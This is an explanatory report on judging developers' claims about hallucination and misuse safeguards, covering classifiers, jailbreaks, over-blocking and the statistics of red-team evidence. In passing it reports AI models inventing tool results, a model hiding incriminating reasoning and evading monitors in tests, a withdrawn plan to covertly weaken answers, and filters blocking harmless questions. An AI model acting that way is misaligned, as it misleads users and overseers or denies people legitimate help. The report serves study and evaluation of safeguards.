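# Evaluating Claimed Safeguards Against Hallucination and Misuse in Deployed AI Assistants

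## Hallucination, misuse and the safeguards against them

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It uses a large language model, which learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word and produces answers by making such predictions repeatedly. Developers commonly make two promises about their assistants. The first is that they rarely hallucinate, meaning that they rarely present as fact something that is false or has no basis in their sources. The second is that they resist misuse, meaning that they won't help people do harmful things, such as break into a computer system. A safeguard is any measure for keeping either promise, whether in the model or in the software around it.

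### Kinds of hallucination

The most familiar kind of hallucination is a false statement about the world. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular assistants what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund. All three were wrong, and none admitted ignorance or asked for more context, as a reliable human assistant would have. Declining to answer, or answering "I don't know", is called abstention.

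Other hallucinations concern a document the user has supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary saying that the regulator rejected it. Researchers call this a failure of faithfulness rather than factuality, because the summary is checked against the document and not against the world. A summary can be unfaithful without being false, by adding a true detail that appears nowhere in the article. Brave, the browser company, counts that as a hallucination too in its glossary of AI terms.

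An assistant can also make false statements about its own situation. For example, a user who asks for a summary of a document but forgets to attach it may get a summary anyway. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside digest of Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview, notes that earlier Claude models frequently invented results from tools, such as a database or command line, that had not run. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026) examines a more worrying version, in which a chatbot acting as protector to a vulnerable person reports real-world actions it cannot take. Someone who believes such a report may stop looking for real help.

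Researchers draw the boundaries between these kinds in different places. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses the category "input hallucination" for any material misrepresentation of files, tool outputs or the user's earlier messages. This includes some errors about documents and some about the assistant's situation. *HAD* (2025) divides the field into eleven fine-grained categories. "Confabulation" is a common synonym for hallucination but also has narrower technical uses. Clinicians apply it to patients with brain damage whose statements do not fit their history or circumstances, and *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves it for errors that persist however one rewords the question or changes the model's settings. That paper uses "semantic illusion" for errors where the same model can answer an equivalent question correctly. A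 claim that a model "hallucinates less" is therefore incomplete unless readers know which errors were counted.

Models hallucinate partly because of how they learn. A model that has seen enough text gets spelling and grammar right because they follow patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that after its first stage of training a model will hallucinate at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It should make few errors on country capitals, which appear many times. The result holds even if the training text contains no errors, but it describes the model before further training, which reduces hallucination without eliminating it.

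The errors that remain can be hard to spot. According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), users can miss errors in plausible citations and mostly correct summaries, and may stop checking altogether once assistants are right often enough.

### Misuse and dual use

Misuse is the deliberate use of an assistant to cause harm. One example is unauthorised intrusion, which means entering a computer system without its owner's permission. An assistant might help an intruder find a flaw in the target's software, write code that takes advantage of it (an exploit), and move from the first machine to others on the same network.

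Companies also pay penetration testers to do this. A tester attacks a client's systems, with the client's consent, to find the weak points before a criminal does, and asks an assistant many of the same questions a criminal would. Such a capability is called "dual use" because it serves both attackers and defenders. Anthropic wrote in a 2026 post on its cybersecurity safeguards that the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. An assistant usually has no way to check either, and an intruder can falsely claim to have permission.

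So developers have to use judgement to decide which requests to allow, and their decisions change over time. Anthropic's post sorts requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as fixing a known bug, with two grades of dual use in between. Searching for software flaws is especially hard to classify, because defenders need to find flaws before they can repair them. Anthropic tried to stop Claude Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models could not find. In September 2026, it allowed every user to search source code for flaws with Fable 5.1.

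The Fable 5 rule is based on the idea of uplift, which is how much further a model takes a person towards causing harm than existing tools do. Uplift depends on the date as well as the model. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A model that could find the flaw then, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, would have given an attacker a lot of uplift. The same output provides none today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

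Because the line between dangerous and harmless requests is uncertain, a cautious developer sets its filters to stop some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin". A wider margin lets fewer dangerous requests through but increases over-blocking, the refusal of harmless requests, which affects students, programmers and security staff.

### The usual safeguards

Developers rely on three main safeguards against hallucination. The first is training the model to abstain when it is likely to be wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that hallucination is avoidable because models can abstain, although most benchmarks reward a lucky guess over "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues tried a simple version without retraining, in which a model answered each question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. All four models they tried gave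 fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones.

In retrieval, the system searches the web or a collection of documents and gives the model relevant passages before it answers, so the answer need not come from the model's memory of its training text. Errors still occur when the search misses the right source or the model misreads the passages. Citations attach sources to particular statements so that readers can check them. They don't prevent errors by themselves, and how much they help depends on how well the source matches the statement. Anthropic's help page *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?* warns that Claude can display quotations that look authoritative but have no basis in fact.

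Against misuse there are four common measures:

- Trained refusals. After the first stage of training, the developer teaches the model to turn down harmful requests.
- Classifiers. These are separate, usually smaller AI systems that read requests, outputs or the main model's internal signals and flag or block some of them. Some products pass a blocked request to a weaker model instead of refusing it.
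- Account monitoring. The developer examines use over time, and can catch an attack that somebody has spread over many innocent-looking requests. This requires the developer to keep records of what users type.
- Restricted access. Only people or organisations that the developer has vetted may use the most dangerous capabilities.

The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, groups safeguards by what they do in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards stop people who have access to a system from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards prevent people who would misuse the system from gaining access. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective as people find new ways round them.

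### The model and the deployed system

Of these measures, training to abstain and training to refuse change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Search, citations, classifiers, monitoring and access rules are part of the product built around the model, as is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. The deployed system is the whole product that people use, including the model.

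Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is open to the general public and has classifiers that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Testing the weights alone would give the same result for both, but a member of the public and a vetted researcher who ask for help with the same exploit may get quite different answers. In Anthropic's own tests, the safety instructions in its chat website's system prompt also improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

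Hallucination tests can also differ from the conditions in which a product is used. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1's factual accuracy on questions across 41 topics, without web search or a database. The result measures what the model can recall, but it is weak evidence of how accurate a chat product that looks things up will be. Such a product may do better because it has sources, or may fail in a new way by misreporting them.

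An added safeguard can make some measures worse. When a classifier stops Fable 5.1, an older model can take over the conversation. Anthropic tested the system in this configuration and found slightly worse behaviour on several measures, which testing the newer model alone could not have revealed. The results were worse because the older model was less well behaved, though it was also less able to give serious help to an attacker.

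### An error rate and an adversary

The risks of hallucination and misuse also have to be calculated differently. If 1% of an assistant's answers contain a false statement, someone who asks a hundred ordinary questions can expect about one bad answer, and halving the rate would halve that number. The average is informative because hardly anyone is trying to cause the errors. But it depends on the mix of questions, such as how many are about capital cities and how many are about birthdays. It also treats all errors alike, although an invented load limit for a lift matters much more than an invented acronym.

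The average failure rate of a safeguard against intrusion understates the risk from a persistent attacker, who needs only one success and can keep rephrasing. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the safeguard fails on one attempt in a thousand (*p* = 0.001), an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from each refusal, which raises the figure, and account monitoring can cut them off early, which lowers it. An attacker who finds something that works can also share it, and the next person then needs only one attempt.

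An assistant can have a very low average rate of harmful answers even if a determined person can defeat its safeguard in an afternoon. For misuse, it is more useful to measure how much skill and time a bypass takes, how much harm it then makes possible, and how soon the developer notices. However, an average describes over-blocking well, because over-blocking affects ordinary users during ordinary work.

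Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses before attackers do. A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards. A task-specific jailbreak works on a single task, while a universal jailbreak works on most requests in a harmful domain, so the user can proceed almost as if the safeguards were absent. Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the harmful output they sought. This rate depends on the test's attackers, methods and time limit, and a more patient attacker may do better. Anthropic conceded when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible. Its stated goal was to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

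Developers publish many of their test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and also describes its safeguards. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, studies the cards themselves and compares how openly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report. A safety case goes further than a card by giving a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) works through one for an AI assistant, because red-team results alone are hard to translate into an estimate of risk or a decision about release.

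## What developers say about their safeguards

System cards and launch posts are the main public account of how an assistant's safeguards work, and the company selling the assistant writes them. They are still evidence, because Anthropic, for example, knows better than any outsider what its classifiers look for, and a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product. But the company also chooses the tests, the comparison and the wording of the summary. To judge a claim, a reader can ask what the safeguard protects, against whom, in which configuration of the product, by what measure, compared with what, and on what date.

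### A misuse claim: Claude Fable 5

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives no uplift on cyber tasks relative to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model already on sale. This conclusion is about the filters around Fable 5 rather than the model's own abilities. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which was the strongest model at cyber tasks that Anthropic had evaluated.

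The filtering has two stages. A small detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the main model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). The probe passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of harmful exchanges, altered some to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and then added attacks generated by its own automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses tools, because it thinks such tasks make widespread abuse possible.

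When a request to Fable 5 is blocked in Anthropic's web, desktop or mobile apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app notifies the user. Through the API, the interface that programmers use, a blocked request fails and returns a reason, unless the programmer has set up a fallback. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log event and not in the answer. An evaluator who didn't search the logs could attribute Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

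Anthropic's tests with safeguards off suggest that the fallback to Opus 4.8 mainly withholds the skill of turning a flaw into an attack. In a test based on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 built a full working exploit in 88.4% of 250 attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce a known flaw from a description, Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%. A blocked user therefore still gets a model that is nearly as good at reproducing known flaws, though Opus 4.8 has some cyber safeguards of its own. "No uplift relative to Opus 4.8" doesn't rule out considerable uplift relative to having no AI.

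The evidence for the claim is that the classifiers fired consistently in Anthropic's cyber tests. In one of these, ExploitBench, models try to write exploits for 41 flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, after 27 turns on average. But Anthropic noted in its launch post that the evaluations there involved no attempts to evade the safeguards. The result therefore shows that the classifiers recognise undisguised attacks, which they need to do, but a criminal would disguise an attack. Anthropic's separate claim about disguised attacks was more modest. It expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

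### What the classifiers should block

The launch post described the coverage broadly, as exploitation and other offensive tasks. A later Anthropic post gave examples of each of the four categories of cyber use and explained how Fable 5's classifiers should treat them.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evasion of antivirus software | Block everything |
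| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit writing, searches for flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scans of publicly accessible systems, searches for flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block "a large fraction" |
| Benign use | Fixes for known bugs, log analysis, patch management | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

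Anthropic prohibits activities that help attackers far more than they help defenders, though it concedes that defenders regularly use some of them, such as techniques for evading detection. Illegality alone doesn't determine an activity's category. The high-risk category covers much of a penetration tester's routine work, and when Fable 5 turns a tester away, the classifiers are working as Anthropic designed them to.

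The scheme doesn't cover some harmful uses, such as scams that involve no malware and theft from cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the excluded activities and considers others harmless. A claim that Fable 5 has strong cyber safeguards therefore doesn't show that it will refuse to help with a scam.

Fable 5 blocks a "large fraction" of low-risk requests because of its safety margin. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published as the model returned from a suspension, Anthropic wrote that it had made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, since one that gets only slightly past the classifiers will reach material that is probably harmless.

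That is a sensible design, but it makes failures harder to count. A developer with a wide margin can describe a successful bypass as minor because it reached only the margin, and Anthropic took this view of every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June. Outsiders can judge whether that description is fair only if they know what the bypass produced and where the developer had drawn the line beforehand.

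### Claims that change after publication

The original Fable 5 system card described a safeguard that would make Fable 5 less effective, without telling the user, when someone asked for help building frontier language models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the passage on his blog on 10 June, the day after launch. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the backlash was so intense that Anthropic gave way that same evening and promised a visible switch to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic then rewrote the card, as a changelog entry for 11 June records, so a quotation from "the Fable 5 system card" could describe either safeguard.

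The November release kept the split between a public Fable and a restricted Mythos but changed the fallback for flagged requests (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In June, flagged requests in the apps went to Opus 4.8, which was then the most recent Opus model and the next-best model available. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, most flagged cybersecurity requests now go to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5, even though the considerably newer Opus 5.5 is available.

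Monitoring has become less uniform too. At the June launch, Anthropic required every customer to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. It is now preparing a system that would monitor data stored in a customer's own infrastructure. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with no retention. A claim that relies on Anthropic reviewing stored conversations presumably doesn't hold for those customers yet.

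The Fable 5.2 page also shows why configuration matters. In its benchmark table, the cybersecurity scores in the "Fable 5.2" column come from Mythos 5.2, as small labels in the cells indicate. They measure what vetted organisations can get, which is not available to members of the public who buy Fable 5.2. The same rows have no score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. One row has a score for an OpenAI model, but according to a footnote, each laboratory's result on that test comes from different tasks, so the two scores cannot be used to rank the companies.

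A claim about Fable's safeguards does not carry over to other Claude models, because Anthropic fits each model's safeguards to the danger it sees in that model. It gave Claude Sonnet 5, which is much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5, safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

### OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra

Two days before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI described similar layers in *Path to Astra* (2026): trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and offline detection, which means searching for abuse afterward and disrupting it. Some of the classifiers read the model's internal activations, as Anthropic's probe does. OpenAI had more to guard against than with earlier models. It judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding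 each step.

Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike the ExploitBench runs, these tests included attempts to get past the safeguards. OpenAI offered the number as evidence of improvement in the model itself, so it probably leaves out the classifiers. Other safeguards in the deployed product might have blocked the remaining 8.5% of requests, but an attacker may also know a jailbreak that OpenAI's set lacks. The post doesn't describe the set's size or contents, so the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative than the 91.5% alone. Comparing the 91.5% with Anthropic's 407 in 410 doesn't show that Anthropic's safeguards are stronger, because Anthropic's figure is for a filter facing undisguised requests, while OpenAI's is for a model facing disguised ones.

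OpenAI also varies the protection by account. Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, so the same prompt can get different answers from different users. A tester whose account hasn't been assessed as higher risk will see the more permissive setting.

OpenAI also counts the model itself as a possible adversary. Astra might do something harmful that no user asked for, so OpenAI added monitors that check its reasoning and actions and can stop a task. *Safety overview* (2026), which OpenAI published on launch day, reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors in tests that pushed it to do so. This admission is credible because it weakens the case for one of OpenAI's own safeguards. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so all these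 results are for an earlier model.

### A hallucination claim

Developers disclose much less about hallucination. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic says it trains Claude to answer when it is confident and decline when it is not, to avoid inventing facts or sources, and to avoid claiming capabilities it lacks. These are training aims and can't be checked. The card's checkable claim is that Mythos 5 achieved a higher net score than every previous Claude model on two of four tests of factual recall.

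The net score is the number of correct answers minus incorrect ones, with abstentions counting as zero. It can rise even when hallucinations increase. Suppose one model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 50, while another gets 60 right and 25 wrong and abstains on 15. The second model has the higher net score, 35 to 30, but gives two and a half times as many wrong answers.

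Anthropic reports that Mythos 5's gains came from answering more questions correctly, whereas Opus 4.8 had improved mainly by abstaining. Opus 4.8 still gave fewer wrong answers than Mythos 5 on three of the four tests, a difference that is lost when Mythos 5 is described as "more factual than its predecessors". A user who wants as many correct answers as possible might prefer Mythos 5, while one who acts on answers without checking them would be safer with Opus 4.8.

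The claim is also limited because Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without web search, as it later did Mythos 5.1. Most people use Fable 5, often with search, and may get answers from Opus 4.8 on flagged topics. Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with earlier Claude models, so the result doesn't show how it compares with OpenAI's or Google's models, although Google designed two of the four tests. The tests usually involve no adversary, except when a user asserts something false or pressures the model to agree.

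Anthropic published a result that counts against its new model, Mythos 5. It tested situational hallucinations with prompts that asked for a tool the model didn't have or mentioned a missing attachment. Mythos 5 invented a response more often than Opus 4.8 did. Anthropic attributes this to the model being more inclined to attempt an answer than to decline, which also helped it on the knowledge questions. A reader who saw only the factual scores would get the wrong impression, so it is worth reading the whole honesty section of a card.

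Developers say little about hallucination in their shorter documents. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 discusses safeguards against cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, and the copying of its models, but none against false statements. OpenAI's *Safety overview* lists the seven most important things to know about the safety of the Astra launch and leaves out hallucination, which is odd because the company had argued a year earlier that hallucination is avoidable. Developers may regard it as a matter of quality rather than safety. The Fable 5.2 product page does promise that the model verifies its own work and keeps itself honest on long tasks, but it gives no error rate that readers could compare with the next version's or a competitor's.

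### Over-blocking, the cost of a safeguard

A developer could prevent all misuse by blocking every request, so any claim about how much misuse a safeguard stops is incomplete without some account of the harmless work it also stops. Anthropic published two small numbers for Fable 5 that seem to provide this, though each measures something narrower than a reader might assume.

At launch Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The figure counts sessions with at least one fallback, so a long session with one interruption counts the same as a session in which every request fell back. It includes both justified and mistaken blocks. It is also an average over all users, most of whom never raise a sensitive topic. If 3% of sessions were about biology and every one of them triggered a fallback, the overall figure could still be below 5%, while biologists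 would hardly ever reach Fable 5. This is close to what Anthropic intended, since it had arranged for most requests related to biology and chemistry to go to Opus 4.8. Understanding AI's reporter gave the question "What is protein?" as an example of how strict the filters were.

The other number is the over-refusal rate. Anthropic wrote single requests on sensitive but acceptable subjects, across 16 policy areas and seven languages, and counted how often the model declined to engage. Fable 5 declined 0.01% of them through the API without a system prompt, and 0.49% on the chat website. Anthropic ran this test with the switch to Opus 4.8 active, so if Fable 5's classifiers stopped a harmless question and Opus 4.8 answered it, the test would presumably record no refusal. That would explain how a product with unusually strict filters could have such a low refusal rate. If so, the figure is also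 a poor measure of how often a customer who pays for Fable 5 gets an answer from Opus 4.8 instead.

The website's system prompt raised the share of harmful requests that Fable 5 handled safely from 96.94% to 98.51%, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests from about one in 10,000 to about one in 200. Because the two settings were compared on matching sets of prompts, these figures show both the safeguard's benefit and its drawback. Claims about the cyber classifiers rarely include both measurements. When Anthropic trained a new classifier before Fable 5's return, it acknowledged that the change would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more in its announcement.

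Anthropic has since loosened some of these filters. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions and some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* shows that dual-use biology still triggers the classifier, as does a margin of content that is very likely benign. Without the starting rate, a biologist cannot work out how many interruptions remain after the 85% cut.

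The term "false positive" can be ambiguous. In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported a wider safety margin and fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. It defined false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block, so a harmless request that the margin catches on purpose might not count, although Anthropic had earlier used the term for such requests. The per-session figures that Axios reported are better evidence that users are interrupted less often, because they include interruptions whether or not the developer intended them.

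OpenAI gave no over-blocking rate in either of its September posts. It warned that Astra's safeguards would create more friction than it ultimately wants, and that they might stop long-running tasks or work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In its *Safety overview*, it also said that Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones, and it referred readers to the full system card for details. The warning is candid and the improvement may be real, but without a rate, a security team cannot plan for how often Astra will block legitimate work.

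### Two studies of developers' documents

Anthropic and OpenAI publish unusually long documents, but researchers who looked at larger samples found many unsupported claims. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule collected 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project that began at Stanford University. Mahule rated how verifiable each claim was on a three-point scale. Only 38.1% were well supported, and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

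Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% around the overall figure, almost exactly what one would calculate if the 412 claims were independent. But claims from the same card probably resemble one another, since a careful team will support most of what it writes, so the real uncertainty is likely wider. The sample also limits what follows for commercial assistants. Hugging Face cards usually describe downloadable models, many of them from small teams, and HELM reports are a benchmark project's accounts of models, not sales documents. The study shows that unsupported safety claims are common in that material, but not that 26.3% is the right figure for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI, or that the poorly supported claims are false.

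Companies mostly write their own standards for whether a safeguard is good enough. OpenAI applied its Preparedness Framework, a company policy on catastrophic risks, when it concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve such policies, including those of Google and xAI, against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve policies would have scored 54%.

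Under the criteria, a framework should state the maximum risk the company will accept, pair each level of dangerous capability with a measurable level of protection, and use risk modelling to show that this protection keeps the remaining risk below the maximum. If the company can't reach that level of protection, it should commit to pausing. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would accept, often because it relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Without a stated limit, nobody can prove that a safeguard keeps risk below it. Median scores were 17% for analysing and evaluating risk, which covers these limits and thresholds, and 21% for the safeguards themselves and the checks on them. Phrases such as "may consider" also left companies free to decide later, which makes it hard for an outsider to establish that a company has broken a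 commitment.

These percentages depend heavily on the grading criteria. Stelling and colleagues took the criteria from an earlier proposal, which drew on aviation, nuclear power and other industries with decades of practice. The proposal's lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the grading. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involved judgement, and that they assessed whether commitments were present rather than how good they were. A company may also do more or less than it writes down. The grades are from 2025, and Anthropic, for example, had reached version 3.3 of its policy by the time it released Fable 5. The frameworks deal only with catastrophic risks, so even a perfect score would not show how often an assistant invents facts or refuses harmless requests.

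## What evidence a safeguard claim needs

Suppose a developer sends its assistant 2,000 harmful requests and the assistant refuses them all. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. A test of that size will usually miss a failure that happens once in 5,000 requests. But the developer can calculate how high the true rate could plausibly be.

### The rule of three

If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* trials pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians look for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

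(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a test of this size would produce at least one failure at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound, because that chance also depends on what one had reason to believe before the test.

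For 2,000 trials the bound is 0.15%, or one failure in about 670 requests. At that rate, someone making 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9985¹⁰⁰⁰). So a safeguard could pass all 2,000 trials and still probably fail against a persistent attacker. To show that the attacker's chance over 1,000 attempts is at most 5%, the developer would need about 58,000 trials without a failure.

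If a test finds failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is higher. Anthropic's classifiers missed 3 of 410 runs in ExploitBench, an observed rate of 0.7% with an upper bound of about 1.9%.

These calculations assume that trials are independent, which is rarely true of tests. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average size of a group of related trials and *ρ* is the correlation within a group. ExploitBench had 410 runs but only 41 flaws, an average of ten runs per flaw. If the correlation were 0.1, those runs would be equivalent to about 216 independent ones.

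Real attacks aren't independent either. Suppose the failure rate is 0.15% because one attack method in 670 always works and the others never do. Someone who tries one of the others 1,000 times will fail every time, while someone who has read about the working method will succeed on the first try, so the 78% figure applies to neither of them.

### How far a clean result should shift belief

An upper bound limits the failure rate, but it doesn't measure how strongly a test favours one view of a system over another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this by comparing two hypotheses. On the first, the model produces harmful output at a rate *p*₁. On the second, it does so at a lower rate *p*₀. Either kind of model could pass a test without a failure, but the safer one is more likely to. The likelihood ratio for a clean result is the first model's chance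 of passing divided by the second's:

Λ = [(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)]ⁿ

The new odds on the riskier hypothesis are the earlier odds multiplied by Λ. If Λ is 1, the test has provided no evidence, and if Λ is near 0, the test strongly favours the safer hypothesis.

In the main examples *p*₀ is half of *p*₁ because, according to Kaur, safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model passes every prompt in a test of that size and the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, Λ is about 0.07, and someone who began with even odds should be 93% confident in the lower rate. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77 and the same person should be only 56% confident. The evidence is weaker in the second case because a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time.

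The formula can be turned round to find how many prompts a test needs. If τ is the likelihood ratio that the tester wants to reach, then

*n* ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)] ≈ −ln τ / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

A harm that is ten times rarer therefore needs about ten times as many prompts, as Kaur's figures show:

| Shift in the odds from a clean result | 1% against 0.5% | 0.1% against 0.05% | 0.01% against 0.005% |
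|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

How far the evidence should have to shift the odds depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds that a system is safe, and who considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay, should require evidence that multiplies those odds by a hundred. The calculation is exact, but the starting odds and the relative harm of the two mistakes are matters of judgement.

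The strength of the evidence also depends on which rates are compared. With 520 prompts, a clean result favours a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by a factor of nearly fourteen. But for a serious harm, 0.5% may be unacceptable too, so this comparison alone doesn't establish safety. A developer could also make its evidence look stronger by choosing a higher alternative rate, *p*₁, because a clean result would then favour the lower rate by a larger factor. Kaur recommends that developers register their target rates and decision criteria in advance, which would prevent this.

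Kaur also finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts, this happens when *p*₁ is above about 0.13%. For example, at a rate of 1% the riskier model should fail about five times, so seeing only one failure also favours the safer hypothesis. The finding doesn't apply to whether anyone can make a system produce a particular output at all, such as whether a universal jailbreak exists. One reproduced failure nearly settles that kind of question, while a clean test of a rare event is very weak evidence.

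For the rarest harms, larger tests stop being practical. If a developer can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot produce even a twofold shift once *p*₁ falls below about one in 72,000. Kaur says the developer would then need some other kind of evidence, but doesn't claim that any particular harm is that rare.

### Why a high attack success rate can mean little

The same reasoning applies to red-teaming, even though red-teamers adapt as they go instead of working through a fixed list. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a red-team campaign gets harmful output from an unsafe system, and *q*₀ the same chance for an acceptably safe one. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀).

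In one of Kaur's invented examples, *q*₁ is 90% and *q*₀ is 10%, so one failed campaign shifts the odds ninefold towards safety. At a harm rate of 0.1%, it would take about 4,400 prompts from a fixed benchmark to shift them as much. If *q*₀ is 85%, five failed campaigns together shift the odds less than ninefold. If *q*₀ is also 90%, a failed campaign is no evidence, because it was equally likely against either system.

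An attack success rate on unsafe systems corresponds only to *q*₁, so it cannot distinguish between these cases. A red team can appear to succeed against a safe system by counting the wrong thing. If it counted harmless answers from Fable 5's safety margin as successes, it might report breaking every version of the product, including one that never gave an attacker useful help. A stricter definition of success would lower the attack success rate but make the test more informative.

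To estimate *q*₁, testers need a positive control, a system they know is unsafe and on which their method should work. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their methods succeed on them. For a safeguard, the control could be a copy of the product with a deliberate gap in its classifiers. If the red team failed to find the gap, its failure to break the finished product would be weak evidence. Estimating *q*₀ is harder still, because testers need a system they already know is acceptable.

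Testers also have to count trials correctly. If an expert tries a hundred prompts, choosing each one based on the last answer, the whole campaign counts as one trial. A second trial requires a different person, or at least a fresh start that uses nothing from the first. A developer that reported the hundred prompts as independent trials would greatly exaggerate its evidence.

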